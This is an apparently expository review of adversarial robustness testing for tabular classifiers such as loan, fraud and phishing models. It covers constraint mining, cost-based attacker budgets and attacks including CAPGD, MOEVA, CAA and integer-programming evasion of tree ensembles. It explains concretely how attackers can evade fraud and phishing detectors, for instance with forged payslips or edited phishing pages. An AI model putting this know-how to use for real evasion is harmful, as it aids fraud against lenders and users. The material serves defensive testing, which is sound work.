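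3. If the row breaks a mined rule, a solver called Z3 looks for values that satisfy all of them. It may change up to half of the columns, and CaFA searches for the smallest number that is enough.

The repair works better here than it did for Simonetto and colleagues. On the bank data, before the third stage, one version of the attack made a neural network misclassify 77.1% of rows, but only 9.9% of rows were misclassified and also satisfied the rules. After the repair, 54.5% were misclassified, and 28.4% were misclassified and also satisfied the rules.

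Ben-Tov and colleagues measured both kinds of error in their rules. To find false rules, they counted how many untouched test rows the rules accept. To find missing ones, they took accepted rows, deliberately broke one of the hand-made rules in each, and counted how many of the spoiled rows the mined rules catch. On the bank data they found:

| Rule set | Number of rules | Genuine rows accepted | Spoiled rows caught |
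|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100.0% |

The chosen set has the best balance of the two figures, but it still rejects 11.7% of genuine bank customers as impossible. The corresponding sets reject 15.3% of genuine rows in the Adult census data and 4.6% in the phishing data. These rejections add up because each rule has a 1% tolerance and there are thousands of rules.

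The choice of rules changes the security result considerably. CaFA produced valid adversarial examples for about 78% of the bank rows with a poor set of rules, and for about 30% with a set close to the chosen one. Ben-Tov and colleagues take the drop as a sign of how much harder good constraints make an attack. Some of the drop must be genuine, but a set that rejects one real customer in nine will also reject some real attacks. The measure of spoiled rows has a similar flaw, since a mined rule scores better on it by rejecting married students.

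The best evidence on whether the mined rules help is a small case study. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 recent phishing pages and tried to edit each by hand so that its columns matched the row the attack had generated. One set of edits made the web address one character longer with one digit fewer, and added an email function to code that never runs. The edited page looked the same and evaded the detector. About 55% of the pages could be edited to evade it, but adding the mined rules brought no improvement over changing as few columns as possible. The miner had found coarse rules, such as that an address cannot contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler ones about the proportions of different kinds of links.

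### Checking the rules

The basic check is the share of unmodified rows that break at least one rule. These rows must be held out when the rules are learned, because a method like Valiant's deletes every rule that its own data breaks. Sheatsley and colleagues learned rules from the training rows alone and found that 1.7% of test rows broke a rule in the network data and 0.45% in the phishing data. For the network data, learning from the training rows left 5,874 rules, 544 more than learning from the full dataset, presumably because the extra rows broke those 544.

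The overall share of rows that violate the rules can be low even when the rules exclude the whole critical class. If frauds make up 0.17% of payments, a miner that tolerates 1% of violations may keep a rule that every fraud breaks, and that rule would exclude exactly the rows that the test is about. The tester should therefore compute the share separately for the critical class. The tester should also compute it for recent rows, since a rising share may mean that the business has changed since the rules were written.

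When genuine rows break a rule, the right fix depends on the cause. Faulty records, such as those with dummy dates, should be cleaned or exempted from the rule. If rounding causes the violations, the rule needs a tolerance. If the rows are correct, the rule is false and should be removed.

This check can find false rules but not missing ones, since an empty list of rules accepts every row. Testing the rules on deliberately corrupted rows, as Ben-Tov and colleagues did, can reveal some missing rules, provided that the corrupted rows really are impossible. A rule that rejects few held-out rows may still be false, because attackers look for unusual combinations and the held-out sample may contain none of the ones they would use.

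When experts cannot determine which mined rules are real, it makes sense to run the attack twice, first with only the rules that hold by definition and then with the mined rules added. If the attack succeeds on 40% of rows in the first run and 15% in the second, the 25-point difference depends on rules that nobody has confirmed.

### Staying close to real data

Another approach replaces written rules with a model that has learned what real rows look like. The surrogate of Mathov and colleagues partly does this, since its first component is meant to capture the correlations between columns. A generative model, trained on a table to produce new, similar rows, could serve the same purpose. An attack would then search only among rows the model can produce.

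Generators often produce impossible rows. *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2024) trained five generators on six tables and checked the generated rows against known rules.

| Data | Number of rules | Generated rows that broke at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 8 | 3.0–11.1% |
| Hospital patients | 31 | 78.2–99.9% |
| Loans | 4 | 3.9–100% |
| Credit lines | 7 | 41.6–57.0% |
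| Steel plate faults | 4 | 63.7–74.3% |
| News articles | 5 | 44.8–72.6% |

The ranges run from the best generator to the worst. Many of the rules are very simple, for example that a patient's highest haemoglobin level is at least as high as the lowest. The hospital figures are so bad partly because small errors accumulate. If a generator broke each of 31 rules independently in one row out of ten, 96% of its rows would break at least one. The loan figures probably understate the generators' errors, because the four rules leave out the annuity formula.

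Stoian and colleagues fixed the violations by adding a layer to the end of the generator. It goes through the columns in a set order, calculates the range that the rules and the earlier columns allow, and moves any value outside that range into it. For example, if the highest haemoglobin level comes first and is 12, a "lowest" level of 14 becomes 12. With this layer, no generated row broke a rule, and producing 1,000 rows took hardly any longer. But the layer handles only linear inequalities between continuous columns, so it could not enforce the annuity formula. The experiment concerned synthetic data rather than attacks, but it shows that rows can resemble real data and still break the rules, so the rules need to be written down.

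Resemblance is still worth measuring because a valid row may look odd enough to attract attention. Itzhakev and colleagues propose two criteria. The first, coherence, uses anomaly detectors, which are programs that learn what is normal and flag what is not. The researchers train one detector for each class and compare an altered row with the class that the model now assigns to it. To be coherent, a bad loan application that the model approves must look like a good application, not just any application.

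The second criterion uses SHAP, a method that estimates how much each column contributed to the model's decision. An altered row counts as inconsistent if any column's contribution lies outside the range seen in genuine rows of the same class.

The researchers tested seven attacks on tree ensembles, using data on Twitter users, intensive-care patients and video streams. On the Twitter data, two kinds of detector flagged every row from the boundary attack but only 1–2% of genuine rows. This attack starts from a random row of the wanted class and moves towards the original. One of the detectors also flagged many rows with much smaller changes, so being close to the original does not make a row look normal.

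The two criteria can give very different results. On the video data, one detector flagged at least 85% of the rows from nearly every attack. But only 0.4% of the rows from an attack on one model that picked columns at random had an unusual SHAP value. Neither figure alone is enough to tell whether a company would notice the attack.

An unusual row can still be possible. A lender will process an odd application unless something stops it, so a tester who discards every row that a detector flags as unusual is adding a rule the lender doesn't apply. The tester should report the share of flagged rows separately, next to the attack's success rate. If the lender does run such a detector, it is part of the system under test, and the tester should try to evade it.

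The comparison also needs a control group of genuine applicants whom the model wrongly approves. Their rows may look unusual among those of good applicants, although nobody has tampered with them. If a detector flags 60% of the altered rows and 50% of these unaltered ones, it is mostly detecting the model's errors rather than manipulation.

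## Setting the attacker's budget: distance, cost and visibility of a change

Rules about which rows are possible do not limit how much an attacker changes a row. An applicant who earns 48,000 could claim 49,000 or 490,000, and both rows may be valid. The tester therefore also needs to set a budget for the change. Most published tests follow image research and use a single number, epsilon, for every column.

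### One epsilon, many meanings

Suppose a lender's table holds incomes from 0 to 1,000,000, loans of up to 40,000, and terms of 36 or 60 months. After min-max scaling, an L∞ budget of 0.05 has very different effects on the columns of the loan application:

| Column | Largest change allowed | What the applicant could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income (48,000) | 50,000 | Anything from 0 to 98,000 |
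| Loan amount (10,000) | 2,000 | 8,000 to 12,000 |
| Term (36 months) | 1.2 months | Only 36 |
| Employment status (employed) | None | Only "employed" |

Even a budget of 0.05 lets the applicant more than double their income, yet it rules out a 60-month term, which any applicant can choose by ticking a box.

An L2 budget has the same problem. Changing a one-hot category moves the input by a distance of √2, so a budget of 0.5 rules out that change but allows an income to change by 500,000. If the software instead stores each category as a single number between 0 and 1, with "employed" as 0, "self-employed" as 0.5 and "unemployed" as 1, the same budget allows a change from "employed" to "self-employed" but not to "unemployed".

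Before comparing a model with published figures, such as those from TabularBench, a tester should check the code to see how the distance function represents categories. If it uses one-hot codes, a budget of 0.5 allows only changes to numeric columns, however many categorical columns the table has. Distance thresholds in scoring tools such as AURORA depend on the encoding in the same way.

The simplest repair is to give each column its own limit in its original units, for example 12,000 for income and 5,000 for the loan amount. With bⱼ for the limit on column j, the rule is

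|x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ bⱼ for every column j

A loan officer can check these limits, which is hardly possible with an epsilon of 0.05. But the rule ignores how many columns an attacker changes, although changing ten usually takes more effort than changing one.

### Weighting the columns

Another approach is to keep a single budget but make changes to some columns count for more. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* introduced LowProFool, a variant of DeepFool that tries to hide its changes in columns an expert would pay little attention to. It looks for a row that fools the model while minimising

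‖(x′ − x) ⊙ v‖ₚ²

Here v holds one weight per column, and ⊙ multiplies each change by its column's weight. The weight is the absolute value of the column's correlation with the label. If income has a weight of 0.4 and loan amount 0.1, then reducing the loan amount by 4,000 (0.1 after scaling) counts as much as raising income by 25,000 (0.025 after scaling). The weights do not remove the scaling problem. LowProFool also leaves out categorical columns.

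In its original experiments, LowProFool never reached a 100% success rate while keeping its weighted changes satisfactorily small. At 95% success, its weighted changes were smaller than DeepFool's, but of the two attacks, only LowProFool is designed to minimise them. The 2024 study by He and colleagues used other measures and found LowProFool the least subtle of three attacks that search for a small change without a fixed budget.

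The more serious problem for a security test is that a column's importance doesn't measure how hard it is to falsify. Income may be both the most important column and the easiest to falsify, if nobody asks for a payslip. LowProFool would then tend to change other columns, whereas a real applicant would start with income.

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, derived unequal budgets from two sources. One was Shapley values, which measure how much each column contributes to a prediction. The other was the covariance matrix Σ, which records how columns vary together. A budget based on covariance can be written as

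√(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ) ≤ ε

where δ is the list of changes. This is the Mahalanobis distance, and it makes unusual combinations of changes expensive. Suppose loan amount and instalment have a correlation of 0.8, and we measure both in standard deviations. Raising both by one standard deviation then costs 1.05, while raising one and lowering the other costs 3.16. Ordinary L2 distance gives 1.41 in both cases.

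Erdemir and colleagues found that adversarial training with unequal budgets made models more robust in three applications, although their analysis assumes normally distributed data. A covariance budget discourages rows that look odd, but it does not enforce an exact rule such as the annuity formula or account for what a change costs the attacker.

### Counting the attacker's money

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, replace distance with the price of making the change. The idea is older than attacks on image models: researchers described attackers in terms of cost in 2005 and 2006, and later work largely dropped this in favour of p-norms. The attacker pays a price cᵢ for changing column i, and the total must stay within a budget:

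c(x, x′) = c₁(x₁, x′₁) + … + cₘ(xₘ, x′ₘ) ≤ ε

A change of category can have any price, and raising a value can cost more than lowering it. The second part of the framework is the gain g, the amount a successful attack brings in. The attacker's profit, or utility, is

u = g − c(x, x′)

and the attacker goes ahead only if the profit reaches some margin τ. If the attack does not affect the gain, this amounts to a separate budget for every row, ε(x) = g(x) − τ. A thief who insists on a profit of 50 will spend up to 1,950 to disguise a payment of 2,000, but only 150 to disguise one of 200.

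Kireev and colleagues tested this on card payments, home loans and Twitter accounts, using logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. For payments, they used prices in illegal online markets to estimate that disguising the device costs $0.10, a new email domain $0.20, and a different type of card $20. The attacker's gain was the payment amount. For Twitter bots, they priced account age, likes and retweets, and used the number of followers as the gain. The table shows their attack's success rate, averaged over the three models.

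| Limit on spending | Card payments | Twitter bots |
|---|---|---|
| Lower fixed budget ($10 for payments, $1,000 for bots) | 45.3% | 80.2% |
| Higher fixed budget ($30 for payments, $10,000 for bots) | 56.6% | 85.4% |
| No more than the gain from that row | 56.2% | 21.6% |
| None | 68.2% | 87.0% |

A budget of $10 covers a new device and email domain but not a new card. By these prices, about 45% of the attacks on payments could succeed for 30 cents, and another 11 percentage points depended on getting a different card. (All three changes together cost $20.30, so it is hard to see why removing the $30 limit raised success any further.)

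The Twitter results show how misleading a fixed budget can be. At $1,000 the models look almost defenceless, but only about a fifth of the attacks would earn back their cost, assuming a follower is worth a dollar. If followers were worth ten dollars each, many more attacks would be profitable.

On the home loans, the average successful attack made a profit of $400,000 to $600,000. This figure is much less informative, because Kireev and colleagues counted the whole loan as gain, which fits only a borrower who never intends to repay. They also charged one dollar for each extra dollar of income, mainly to show that the method can handle numeric columns, although a false income costs nothing on a form that nobody checks. They avoided columns that depend on each other, so a tester whose data has such columns must add constraints.

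The same two changes to the loan application show how much the attacker's intentions matter. Suppose a forged payslip costs 200.

| Change | Distance after min-max scaling | Cost to a borrower who will repay | Cost to a fraudster who will not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim an income of 60,000, with a forged payslip | 0.012 | 200 | 200 |
| Take 60 months instead of 36 | 1 | 1,389 in extra interest | 0 |

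The extra interest is the difference between 60 instalments of 222.44 and 36 of 332.14. If the borrower's only alternative is another lender's loan, which costs 600 more, approval saves them 600. They would then come out 400 ahead by forging the payslip, but lose 789 by choosing the longer term. The fraudster gains 10,000, so they can easily afford the payslip, and they do not care about the term. A distance between rows cannot capture this difference, because both people submit the same row.

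A bank does not know what attackers pay, and Kireev and colleagues accept that their defences depend on estimates of the attacker's costs, budget and gains. But they point out that a lower bound on the costs is enough, since an attacker whose real costs are higher than the estimate can do less. For the same reason, the tester should use the highest plausible gain. Choosing an epsilon requires a similar judgement about what attackers can do, but in units that are harder to check.

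### How large are the changes that standard attacks make?

*TabAttackBench*, which He and colleagues published in revised form in November 2025, measures how often attacks succeed and how noticeable their changes are. Three of its five attacks limit the size of the change under the L∞ norm: FGSM, PGD, and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start. The other two, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W), search for the smallest L2 change that fools the model.

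The attacks targeted logistic regression, a simple neural network and two transformers, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer. Three of the 11 tables mix numbers and categories: census incomes (Adult), criminal justice (COMPAS) and electricity. The other eight contain only numbers and cover particle physics (two tables), red and white wine, house data, software defects, breast cancer and speech sounds, and few of the tables involve anyone with a reason to attack.

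He and colleagues use four measures, and for each of them a lower value means a subtler change:

| Measure | Formula | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | ‖x′ − x‖₂ | Overall size of the change |
| Sparsity | (number of changed columns) / d | Share of the d columns that changed |
| Deviation | Share of rows where (x′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x′ − μ) > χ² | Share of altered rows that are outliers |
| Sensitivity | Sum of abs(x′ⱼ − xⱼ) / σⱼ over numeric columns | Changes to columns whose values vary little |

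Here μ is the average row, σⱼ is the standard deviation of column j, and χ² is a cut-off that few rows would exceed if the data were normally distributed.

They tried budgets from 0.01 to 1, then compared the attacks at a standard setting (0.3 for the L∞ attacks). The next table gives simple averages of their full results over the 44 combinations of model and dataset.

| Attack | Norm | Success rate | L2 distance | Outliers |
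|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L∞ | 89.6% | 1.03 | 96% |
| BIM | L∞ | 91.1% | 0.89 | 92% |
| PGD | L∞ | 91.4% | 0.98 | 91% |
| C&W | L2 | 70.5% | 0.13 | 35% |
| DeepFool | L2 | 91.6% | 0.21 | 45% |

He et al. conclude that L∞ attacks succeed more often and L2 attacks make subtler changes. The averages support only the claim about subtlety. DeepFool, an L2 attack, has the highest success rate, so the apparent advantage of L∞ comes entirely from the poor results of C&W, another L2 attack. C&W ran for only ten optimisation steps in each round of its search, so it may have stopped too early.

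The success rates also include rows that the model already got wrong. On the software data, logistic regression misclassifies 19.25% of unaltered rows. C&W's reported success rate there is also 19.25%, with an average change of zero, so the attack caused no additional errors.

DeepFool's changes are subtler than those of L∞ attacks such as FGSM, but the choice of budget exaggerates the difference. FGSM moves nearly every numeric column by the full budget even when a smaller change would flip the model's decision, whereas DeepFool stops soon after the decision flips. On Higgs, one of the physics tables, the success of the L∞ attacks levelled off at a budget of 0.07. At that budget, an attack can move a row of 28 columns by at most 0.37 in L2 distance. The L∞ attacks moved rows by between 0.92 and 1.30 at the standard budget of 0.3, whereas DeepFool needed less than 0.02.

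Other measures in the benchmark need similar care:

- **Sparsity counts negligible changes.** On the Adult data, C&W altered 99.75% of the simple network's input columns, but the average distance rounds to zero. A tester should count only changes that survive the rounding in the company's own table.
- **Unaltered rows can be outliers.** In that same test, 16% of the rows were outliers although they had barely moved. The tester should subtract the rate for the original rows.
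- **The sensitivity figures do not fit the formula.** For FGSM against the simple network on the speech data, the reported distance implies a sensitivity of at least 1.3, but the published value is 0.38.

He and colleagues combine the four measures into one score using a harmonic mean, because a low value in any one measure strongly affects it. But low values are good here, so one good value can produce a good score even when the other three are bad. FGSM's attack on logistic regression on the breast cancer data changed 99.8% of the columns and turned every row into an outlier. Its score is still better than DeepFool's on the speech data, where 71% of the columns changed and 24% of the rows were outliers. Reporting the four measures separately is safer.

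On the mixed tables, most attacks on neural networks left the one-hot codes almost untouched, while PGD altered about half of their entries. Altering an entry does not by itself change a row's category. He et al. attribute the difference to PGD's projection step, but BIM also has one. PGD's random start, which adds noise to every entry, is a more likely explanation.

### Must a change be inconspicuous, or keep the true label?

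Much of this work assumes that an adversarial example should be hard to notice. Kireev and colleagues reject that requirement for tabular data. They point out that it is unclear whether raising a payment from $200 to $201, or switching from an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible. A thief who gets a $2,000 payment past the detector also does the bank more harm than one who gets $200 past it, however visible the change is.

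The best argument for limiting attacks by visibility is that conspicuous changes get caught. DeepFool's altered rows are more likely than FGSM's to pass an outlier check, which matters to a bank that uses one. Kireev and colleagues can account for this by including the risk of detection in the attacker's gain. If a lender catches 30% of forged payslips, and being caught costs the fraudster 5,000, the expected gain from a loan of 10,000 is 0.7 × 10,000 − 0.3 × 5,000, or 5,500. Visibility then lowers the attacker's expected profit but doesn't determine which changes count as attacks. This approach seems better, provided the lender has some evidence of how often its checks work.

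Whether the altered input must keep its original true class is harder to settle. The usual definition requires it, because otherwise the model would be right to change its answer. Kireev and colleagues drop this condition as well. They consider any feasible, affordable change that achieves the attacker's goal a threat, whatever the true class of the new row.

*TabAttackBench* (He et al.) illustrates "minor yet realistic" changes with a German loan record. The amount rises from 2,384 to 4,606 marks, the term lengthens from 24 to 31.3 months, and the applicant's age falls from 64 to 58.6. The model's prediction changes from repayment to default. But the loan has almost doubled, so the new prediction may well be correct. It is also hard to see why an applicant would want a prediction of default.

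Three loan applicants whom the model rejected at an income of 48,000 and approves at 60,000 can have identical altered rows even though they raised the figure in different ways. The first forged a payslip, the second found a better job, and the third arranged for a friend's company to pay them extra for three months and will return the money after the loan comes through.

Under the rule of Kireev and colleagues, all three changes could count as successful attacks, since each is feasible and leads to approval. The second should not count, because that person really has become a better risk. This person is arguably not an adversary, but an attack program that raises the income column does not distinguish between the two cases.

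The label condition works for the second person but can fail for the first, the forger. If an expert judges from the altered row that someone earning 60,000 would repay, the true label seems to have changed, and the tester drops the case. But the forger still earns 48,000, and the test should find this fraud. The third person's payslips are genuine, so even a careful document check would pass them, although the risk to the lender has not changed.

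Both rules give wrong results when the tester applies them to the row alone, because the label should describe the actual person and loan rather than the entries on the form. If the attacker falsifies a column's value or improves it only temporarily, the original label still applies, and a flipped decision is a model error. If the applicant truly changes the value, the original label may no longer apply, so a flipped decision belongs in the separate count for truthful changes.

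Kireev and colleagues are right about fraud, and their critics are right about honest change. Fraud matters more in a security test, but a tester who ignores honest change may end up training the model to reject people who have improved their finances.

### Choosing a budget and reporting a curve

A tester can set the budget in five steps, all of them before seeing any results:

1. Decide for each column whether the attacker can falsify it, truly change it, or do neither.
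2. Put the lowest plausible price on each change, including the attacker's time. If prices are unavailable, set a limit in the column's own units and ask someone who knows the business to check it.
3. Estimate the highest plausible gain for each row, minus the expected loss from being caught.
4. Let the attacker spend up to that gain, and check that no row costs more to disguise than it brings in.
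5. Repeat the test at several smaller budgets, and once with no limit except the constraints.

If a test must be comparable with published work, it can also include a conventional epsilon, as long as the report converts it into each column's original units and states how the distance handles categorical columns.

Several budgets are necessary because robustness can collapse suddenly. On the software data in *TabAttackBench*, the success of several attacks jumped from the baseline to nearly 100% once the budget passed a certain point. A test at one budget just below that point would have made the models look safe. For a lender, a curve might look like this (the figures are invented):

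| The attacker spends at most | Bad loans that the model still rejects |
|---|---|
| No attack | 70% |
| 50 | 66% |
| 200 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 38% |
| No limit | 35% |

The drop comes at 200, the price of a forged payslip, so confirming incomes with employers, which makes the forgery harder, might help the lender more than retraining the model.

A curve can also reveal a faulty attack. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the share of rejected loans should never rise as the budget grows. In *TabAttackBench*, however, BIM's success rate against FT-Transformer on one of the physics tables fell from 100% to about 40% at the largest budget, because its steps had become too big. With smaller steps and twice as many of them, its success rate stayed high. A tester who sees such a reversal should fix the attack and run it again, and should count any row attacked successfully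 at one budget as a success at every larger budget.

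## Running the attacks on neural networks and tree ensembles

A low attack success rate is evidence of robustness only if the attack searches well. For neural networks with written constraints, the best-tested option is Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA). Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, propose it as the minimum test for any new defence on tabular data. It combines CAPGD, a fast gradient attack, with MOEVA, a slower genetic search that needs only the model's scores.

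### CAPGD

CAPGD is based on the constrained version of PGD that succeeded on only 9.85% of loans. Its designers suspected that the older attack performed poorly because it shrank its steps on a fixed schedule, whether or not the search was making progress. Between steps, it also ignored the constraints, and it always started from the original row.

Like the older attack, CAPGD tries to raise the model's loss ℓ minus the penalties for broken rules:

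L′(x) = ℓ(h(x), y) − Σ penalty(x, ω)

Here h is the model, y the correct label, and the sum runs over all rules ω. The attack then works as follows:

1. Start from the original row. (A second run starts from a random point within the budget.)
2. Take a step of size η along the gradient, and let P move the result back inside the budget: z = P(xₖ + η∇L′(xₖ)).
3. Go three quarters of the way to z and add a quarter of the previous move, which gives the search momentum: xₖ₊₁ = R(P(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁))).
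4. R is the repair. It recomputes every column for which a rule gives an exact formula.
5. Repeat from step 2, for ten steps in the standard setting.

Suppose the loan amount was 10,000 one step ago and is now 9,600, and the gradient step would take it to 8,800. The new amount is 9,600 − 0.75 × 800 − 0.25 × 400, or 8,900. The repair then sets the instalment to 295.61. Because the repair comes after the projection, it can push a row slightly over the budget, so CAA checks the distance again at the end.

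CAPGD starts with a step size of 2ε and halves it by the same rule as AutoAttack. In a ten-step run, it checks progress after steps 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. AutoAttack also returns to the best point found so far when it halves the step size, but the published pseudocode for CAPGD does not include this return.

Simonetto and colleagues removed parts of the attack one at a time to see which matter. The table shows the robust accuracy of one network, TabNet, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

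| Version of CAPGD | Phishing | Loans | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 19.3% | 6.3% | 10.2% |
| No repair after each step | 19.2% | 30.4% | 10.1% |
| No start from the original row | 27.6% | 33.1% | 20.7% |
| No random start | 29.7% | 10.8% | 17.5% |
| No adaptive step size | 34.4% | 7.3% | 42.3% |

The repair helped only on the loan data, probably because it applies only to rules with an exact formula, such as the one for the instalment. The experiment did not include a version without momentum, so how much momentum contributes is unclear.

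Across all datasets and networks, CAPGD succeeded on 6,597 rows where both the older constrained attack and LowProFool failed, and it also succeeded on every row where either of them did. On the botnet data, however, all three gradient attacks failed against all five networks.

### MOEVA

MOEVA comes from the 2021 framework by Simonetto and colleagues. It keeps a population of altered rows and tries to lower three numbers at once:

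- g₁, the model's probability for the critical class, which must fall below the decision threshold;
- g₂, the distance from the original row, which must not exceed ε;
- g₃, the sum of the penalties, which must reach zero.

MOEVA starts with a population of identical copies of the original row, since that row already satisfies every rule. Its designers found this more effective than starting from random rows. In each generation, MOEVA creates new rows by taking a stretch of columns from one parent and the rest from another. It then randomly changes some of the columns that the attacker controls, within each column's limits.

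To decide which rows survive, MOEVA looks for rows that no other row beats on all three numbers. Take three altered loan applications:

| Row | Probability of default | Distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Row A is better than C in every respect, so C drops out first, while A and B stay. The model already misclassifies B at a threshold of 0.5, but B slightly breaks a rule, which a later generation may fix.

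MOEVA's standard setting is 100 generations of 100 new rows, with a population of 200, which takes about 10,000 queries for each row under attack. Since MOEVA uses only the model's scores, it also works on tree ensembles. On four random forests, its success rate ranged from 5.4% of rows (botnet traffic) to 41.5% (loans). An older attack that ignores constraints produced no valid adversarial examples on three of those forests and succeeded on 8.5% of rows on the fourth (phishing).

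### CAA

CAA runs CAPGD on every row that the model classifies correctly, then runs MOEVA on the rows where CAPGD failed. An altered row counts as a success only if the model misclassifies it and it satisfies all the rules and stays within the budget. The table gives the results for one network, VIME, with an L2 budget of 0.5.

| Data | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | Time for MOEVA | Time for CAA |
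|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 92.5% | 56.3% | 56.5% | 49.5% | 70 s | 51 s |
| Loans | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% | 49 s | 13 s |
| Botnet | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 107 s | 116 s |
| Intensive care | 72.3% | 51.4% | 59.4% | 50.3% | 48 s | 41 s |

CAPGD alone took between one and nine seconds in every test. On the loan data, it found most of the adversarial examples, so CAA took nearly three quarters less time than MOEVA. On the botnet data, running CAPGD only made CAA slower.

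The combined attack, CAA, had the best result, or tied for it, in 19 of 20 pairs of dataset and network. In the remaining pair, a graph search called BF* reduced robust accuracy to 53.0%, compared with 53.6% for CAA. BF* was far slower, taking up to 418 times as long.

### Newer attacks

CaFA, which Ben-Tov and colleagues published in 2025, is the main alternative for neural networks. Its gradient attack, TabPGD, changes categories by adding up the gradients for each category over all the steps so far and switching to the one with the largest total. This works better than repairing the one-hot code after each small step, which usually restores the old category. TabPGD's size limit applies only to numeric columns, so it never rules out a change of category.

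An optional extension reruns TabPGD up to 30 times. After each run, it freezes the column that contributed least to the attack, measured by the column's gradient times its change. This cut the number of altered columns by up to half.

In tests with mined rules, CaFA produced more valid adversarial examples than MOEVA on all three datasets. When the attacks had no access to the rules, MOEVA did better against TabNet on two of the three. Ben-Tov and colleagues did not compare CaFA with CAA. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) could not use CaFA in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* because its rule miner cannot handle as many constraints as their datasets have, though *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) used it for tests on tabular data. A tester with a small table can run both attacks and count a row as robust only if both fail.

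### Why tree ensembles need other methods

The score of a tree ensemble changes only in jumps. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes the usual design, in which every path through a tree ends in a leaf that holds a number. A boosted model adds one leaf value from every tree and converts the total into a probability.

A model with a single split might give a score of −1 (reject) if the income is below 50,000 and +2 (approve) otherwise. For an applicant who earns 48,000, the gradient is zero. Estimating the slope from a nearby income doesn't help, because 48,100 also scores −1 and the estimate is (−1 + 1) / 100 = 0. The score changes only if the attack tries raising the income by at least 2,000.

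Several methods avoid this problem, and they differ most in what a tester can conclude when they find nothing.

| Method | What it needs | If it finds no adversarial example | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | Scores | Inconclusive | About 10,000 queries per row |
| Decision-based search | Yes-or-no answers | Inconclusive | Few queries for one column, many for a whole row |
| Transfer from a neural network | Similar data | Inconclusive | Training and attacking one network |
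| Search through the leaves | The trees | Inconclusive | Low |
| Integer programming | The trees | None exists, if the solver finishes | From acceptable to more than a day |
| Bounds on the score | The trees | Proof for some rows, inconclusive for the rest | Low |

#### Searching with yes-or-no answers

A decision-based attack starts from a row that the model approves and moves it towards the rejected row, keeping only changes that preserve the approval. For example, the model may approve an application at an income of 90,000 and reject it at 48,000. Querying the midpoint, 69,000, halves the gap, and 13 such queries locate a threshold to within 10. This search may miss other thresholds if approval does not rise steadily with income. The attack also has to repeat the search for every other column and for combinations of columns.

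#### Using the structure of the trees

A tester who has the model can do better by reading the thresholds directly. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) represents an altered row by the leaf it reaches in each tree. The attack repeatedly moves to a neighbouring combination of leaves that still causes a misclassification but is closer to the original row. It was up to thousands of times faster than integer programming and made smaller changes than decision-based attacks. The tester still has to check the constraints, because the nearest combination of leaves may describe an impossible loan.

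#### Exact search

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, showed how to find the smallest possible change. They rewrite the attack as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and pass it to standard software. Here is a small tree for the loan application:

- Income of at least 50,000: score +2.
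- Lower income, and a loan below 9,500: score +1.
- Lower income, and a loan of 9,500 or more: score −2.

Let p be 1 if the income is below 50,000, and q be 1 if the loan is below 9,500. Let a, b and c stand for the three leaves in the order above, where the leaf that the row reaches is 1 and the others are 0. Suppose a forged payslip costs the applicant 200 and accepting a smaller loan costs 500. The program is then:

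| Line of the program | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Minimise 200(1 − p) + 500q | Find the cheapest change |
| a + b + c = 1 | The row reaches exactly one leaf |
| p = b + c | A low income leads to b or c |
| b ≤ q ≤ 1 − c | The loan amount decides between b and c |
| 2a + b − 2c ≥ 0 | The model approves |

The original application has p = 1, q = 0 and c = 1, so its score is −2. The cheapest solution is p = 0 and a = 1, which means forging the payslip for 200. With many trees, the last line adds up the leaves of every tree. Columns with several thresholds need an extra line to keep them consistent, since an income below 40,000 is also below 50,000.

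The program can include constraints only if they are linear. The annuity formula becomes linear once the term and rate are fixed. At 36 months and 12%, for example, the instalment is 0.0332143 times the loan. The tester can therefore solve one program for each combination of term and rate on offer.

If the solver finishes, no attacker can find a smaller change under the same rules. But the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every ensemble. Kantchelian and colleagues tested their solver on images of handwritten digits. It worked on an ordinary model of 1,000 boosted trees, but was still running after a day on a model they had trained to resist attacks. For that model they used the best change found within an hour, which is a real attack but may not be the smallest.

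The same paper includes a much faster approximation, which repeatedly changes whichever single column raises the score most until the decision flips. It can get stuck if the decision flips only when two columns change together.

#### Proving that no attack exists

Formal verification tries to prove that no row within the budget flips the decision. An integer program can do this if the tester sets the budget as a limit on cost and checks whether any solution exists. A quicker method adds up the highest leaf value that the attacker could reach in each tree. If that total would still lead to rejection, the row is safe within that budget.

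Suppose the attacker can choose any loan amount from 9,000 to 11,000. One tree gives +1 below 9,500 and −2 otherwise. Another gives −1.5 below 9,800 and −0.5 otherwise. The quick method adds the highest leaf from each tree, which gives +0.5, so it cannot rule out an approval. But no loan is both below 9,500 and at least 9,800. The highest total the attacker can reach is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the model rejects every loan in the range. The quick method never wrongly marks a row as safe, but it cannot prove every safe row safe.

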